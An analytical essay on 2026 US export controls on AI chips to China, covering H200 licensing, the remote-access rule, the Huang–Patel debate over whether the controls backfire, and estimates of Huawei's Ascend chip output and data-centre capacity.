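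The exporter also had to certify that sales to China would not make American customers wait longer for their chips. It could ship to China no more than half as many units as it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the testing had to take place on US soil. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, and Washington charged a 25% tariff on them.

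The rule doesn't name Nvidia's H20 or AMD's MI308, the weaker chips whose sales Washington had let resume in 2025. It covers "less advanced chips", but only those on sale in the United States. The H20 and MI308 were designed for China, so a cap set at half of American sales would presumably have left little or nothing to ship. Their sales probably still depended on the earlier arrangement.

| Chip | US position, February 2026 | Chinese position, February 2026 |
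|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Sales allowed to resume in 2025 | Imports blocked in 2025 |
| AMD MI308 | Sales allowed to resume in 2025 | Not publicly clear |
| Nvidia H200 | Licences considered case by case | Purchases only in "special circumstances" |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Refusal presumed | Not applicable |

The phrase "special circumstances" comes from investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026), which doesn't define it. On the day the new policy came out, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. In late February the Commerce Department still knew of no H200 sales to Chinese customers.

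### What changed later in the year

Washington approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's Hopper generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

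Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had presumably cleared the US controls. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

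Meanwhile Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' computing outside China. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. That requirement dated from 2023, but officials had stopped enforcing a related rule in 2025, and it had become unclear whether Chinese companies could buy through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, as Quartz (2026) explained. The January rule had also kept the presumption that licences for these purchases would be refused, so on paper a Chinese company could get an H200 more easily in China than in Malaysia.

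A Chinese lab could still rent someone else's chips. The rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

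The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, equivalent to 750 H200s or about 300 standard Blackwells. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips among sites, because the rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies when an operator starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips.

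Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk that they will be diverted to China.

Unemployment Labs thinks V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, which is seven or eight times the new limit. If DeepSeek rented them abroad, it could not do so again without a licensed supplier. Whether such rentals were legal before November is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the status of past arrangements "contestable".

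### The argument that controls backfire

The best-known critic of the controls is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until it announced his resignation in November. In 2025 he told reporters that export control "was a failure" and had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He argued this more fully in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, about nine days before V4's release, and warned that it would be "a horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first.

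By Huang's count, half the world's AI developers are in China. He argued that if they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will tune their models for Huawei's, and those models will then run worse on American hardware. Because much of the world uses open Chinese models, customers in the Middle East and poorer countries would have a reason to buy the chips those models run best on. The world would end up with an open-source ecosystem on foreign chips and a closed one on American chips.

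He also denied that the controls could keep computing power from China. He said China has abundant energy and a large chip industry, so its companies can get the same result by connecting more of their weaker chips.

The Commerce Department had accepted part of this argument in January. Its under secretary for industry and security, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Congress was less persuaded, and when V4 was about to launch, lawmakers were pressing to add DeepSeek to the government's list of restricted companies, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’*.

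AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter article, applies Huang's argument to V4. Before V4, Chinese developers had mostly strategic reasons to use Huawei's CANN and few practical ones. V4 gave them a leading model to work on. As developers run it, they find bottlenecks, Huawei improves its kernels and compiler, cloud companies gain experience, and DeepSeek can design its next model to fit the chips better. Huawei then needs only to be good enough for a given job, which is much easier than matching Nvidia. AI Proem limits the claim to inference and accepts that CANN is still far behind CUDA. It adds that someone can think the controls are necessary and still admit that they have this effect.

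Patel doubted that tuning a model for one kind of chip locks a lab into it. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, he said, so a lab can evidently change hardware. Huang answered that changing takes a lot of work. His answer has some merit. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a different Patel, argues that DeepSeek designed its experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips and that they therefore run poorly on Google's chips, according to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. DeepSeek could design a future model for the Ascend 950 in the same way.

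V4 wasn't that model, since it ran well on Nvidia's chips from the first day. AMD's users had a worse start, partly because of AMD's own software.

### The reply

Dwarkesh Patel argued that controls would help even if China had some chips. Anthropic had just restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Patel said a lead of even a few months gives companies time to repair such flaws before a Chinese lab has a comparable model. More chips would also let an attacker run many more copies of such a model at once. Huang thought China had already passed the threshold for this danger, while Patel thought every additional chip mattered.

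By this standard, V4 is decent evidence for the controls. DeepSeek and CAISI estimated that it trailed the best American models by 3 to 8 months, which is the sort of lead Patel had in mind. DeepSeek also admitted at launch that it was short of computing power, so more chips would have helped.

But the lag may have other causes. DeepSeek had lost core researchers and spent months adapting its software to Huawei's chips. It also became more efficient because chips were scarce. Trivium China credits that scarcity with driving V4's innovations but argues that it also limits how far DeepSeek can go.

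### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. ChinaTalk compared that to one week of American chip production, adjusted for quality, and Epoch AI's figures give almost the same answer. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as fast as an Ascend 950 and that Nvidia will make roughly 6 million chips in the year. By those estimates, Huawei's 750,000 chips equal about 107,000 B300s, slightly less than the roughly 115,000 chips Nvidia makes in a week.

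Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026, with roughly 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. They attribute much of the gap to US restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, so it can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, bigger supernodes and, from 2030, stacked layers of circuits. Somala and Bye still expect it to be about four years behind at the end of the decade.

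Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what this means on the ground. It is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity in three steps:

1. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
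2. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with whichever chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. Three buildings were running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.
3. They converted these into the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100s, counting a 910C as 0.76 of one. The result was 81,000.

That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nobody has counted the chips, and the 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. Even the top of the range leaves a very large gap. DeepSeek's reported plan for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would roughly match Horinger, since Somala and Bye rate a 950 at half an H100. (The newer chip rates lower than the 910C presumably because they compared it in FP8, in which the H100 is twice as fast as with 16-bit numbers.)

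These estimates are hard to reconcile with some of what Huang said. He told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in its record year, but Cottier and Bye estimate that it had sold about 1.5 million 910B and 910C chips in total over several years, up to the end of March 2026. Huang also said that the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that China already had plenty.

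Abundant energy can't make up for a shortage of chips either. Horinger's figures imply about 2 kilowatts per chip, so Huawei's entire output for 2026 would need about 3 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China's data centres already have more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. China therefore has room for all the chips Huawei can make. The paper also rejects the common belief, which Huang had repeated, that Chinese data centres stand empty.

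### The same facts applied to both arguments

| Fact | The backfire argument | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| V4 ran on Huawei's chips on release day | Supports it | Little bearing, since V4 ran on Nvidia's chips too |
| DeepSeek later published its Ascend kernels and serving code | Supports it, as other labs can build on them | Counts against it, since the shortage helped to produce a rival platform |
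| V4 trailed American models, and DeepSeek rationed V4-Pro | Little bearing | Supports it, though the lag had other causes |
| Huawei makes about a 25th of Nvidia's computing power | Counts against it for now, as Huawei has few chips to spare for export | Supports controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Beijing held back about 600,000 H200s | Counts against it | Also counts against it, because part of the shortage was Beijing's choice |

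Noah Smith, an economics blogger who scored the debate between Huang and Patel, distinguishes two export controls, the ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China and the ban on selling it finished AI chips. Separating them removes part of the disagreement, because he finds very little debate about the equipment ban. That ban keeps Huawei's production low, while the chip ban gives Chinese labs a reason to use Huawei's chips at all. A government could in principle keep the equipment ban and drop the chip ban, and the January rule was a small step in that direction.

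### What would have happened without the controls

Beijing made replacing imported chips a goal in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, seven years before Washington restricted AI chips. The US controls made the goal more urgent, but Beijing would have favoured Huawei to some extent anyway.

DeepSeek might well have made its failed attempt to train on Ascend chips in 2025 even without the controls, since officials reportedly encouraged it and DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips to go back to. It would probably also have given Huawei early access to V4, because sending a copy took little effort and pleased the government.

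The months of rewriting V4 for Ascend are harder to explain by policy alone. The work probably delayed a product that was already late, and AI Proem notes that Nvidia's chips would have been much easier to use. A lab that could buy as many Blackwells as it wanted might have done the minimum for Huawei and launched sooner. The same goes for serving V4 to customers on Huawei's chips. Chinese internet companies would surely also have bought more from Nvidia, as their $16 billion of orders in 2025 suggest.

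Other Chinese labs face the same US rules, so if the controls were enough to push a lab to Huawei, most of them should have moved too. ChinaTalk says they relied instead on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips rented abroad, while DeepSeek faced a greater expectation to prove the worth of Chinese hardware. That suggests politics is why DeepSeek went further than its rivals. But the contrast isn't complete, because DeepSeek also seems to have started training V4 on Nvidia Blackwells, and Meituan trained LongCat on Chinese chips.

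The H200 is the closest thing to a test of whether US controls were the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales. Washington loosened its rule in January, but sales recovered only slightly because Beijing limited imports. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips stored in Hong Kong have more than seven times the computing power of Horinger, and between half and four-fifths of what Huawei was expected to produce in all of 2026. Beijing left them there while Chinese companies were short of chips.

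Huang could fairly answer that US controls had already done the harm. After three years of changing rules, Beijing had reason to fear that Washington would cut off the supply again, and the H200 was an old chip. So the episode shows that Beijing now restricts Nvidia by choice, but not that it would have done so without the earlier US restrictions.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

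The November rule will better test whether the controls backfire. It stops Chinese labs from renting Nvidia chips, which Beijing had apparently left them free to use, and most of the effect should come after the February deadline. If those labs then move their training to Huawei's chips, that will be the most direct evidence so far that the controls backfire. If they mainly release weaker models or release them later, the controls are working as their defenders intend. Both could happen, and judging the controls would then depend partly on the size of the delay.

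If Beijing released the H200s, that would also help show whether labs use Huawei only because they are short of chips. Labs that do should then put less effort into Ascend, and their next models should arrive on it later or run worse. If DeepSeek kept up its work on Ascend with plenty of H200s available, scarcity could not be the main reason. The remaining explanations would be pressure from Beijing and a habit formed under the controls, and only an official instruction or an account from inside DeepSeek could show which was right.

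Huang worries more about customers outside China. Signs that this worry is justified would be Huawei exporting Ascend chips in quantity and a major open model running clearly worse on Nvidia's chips than on Huawei's.
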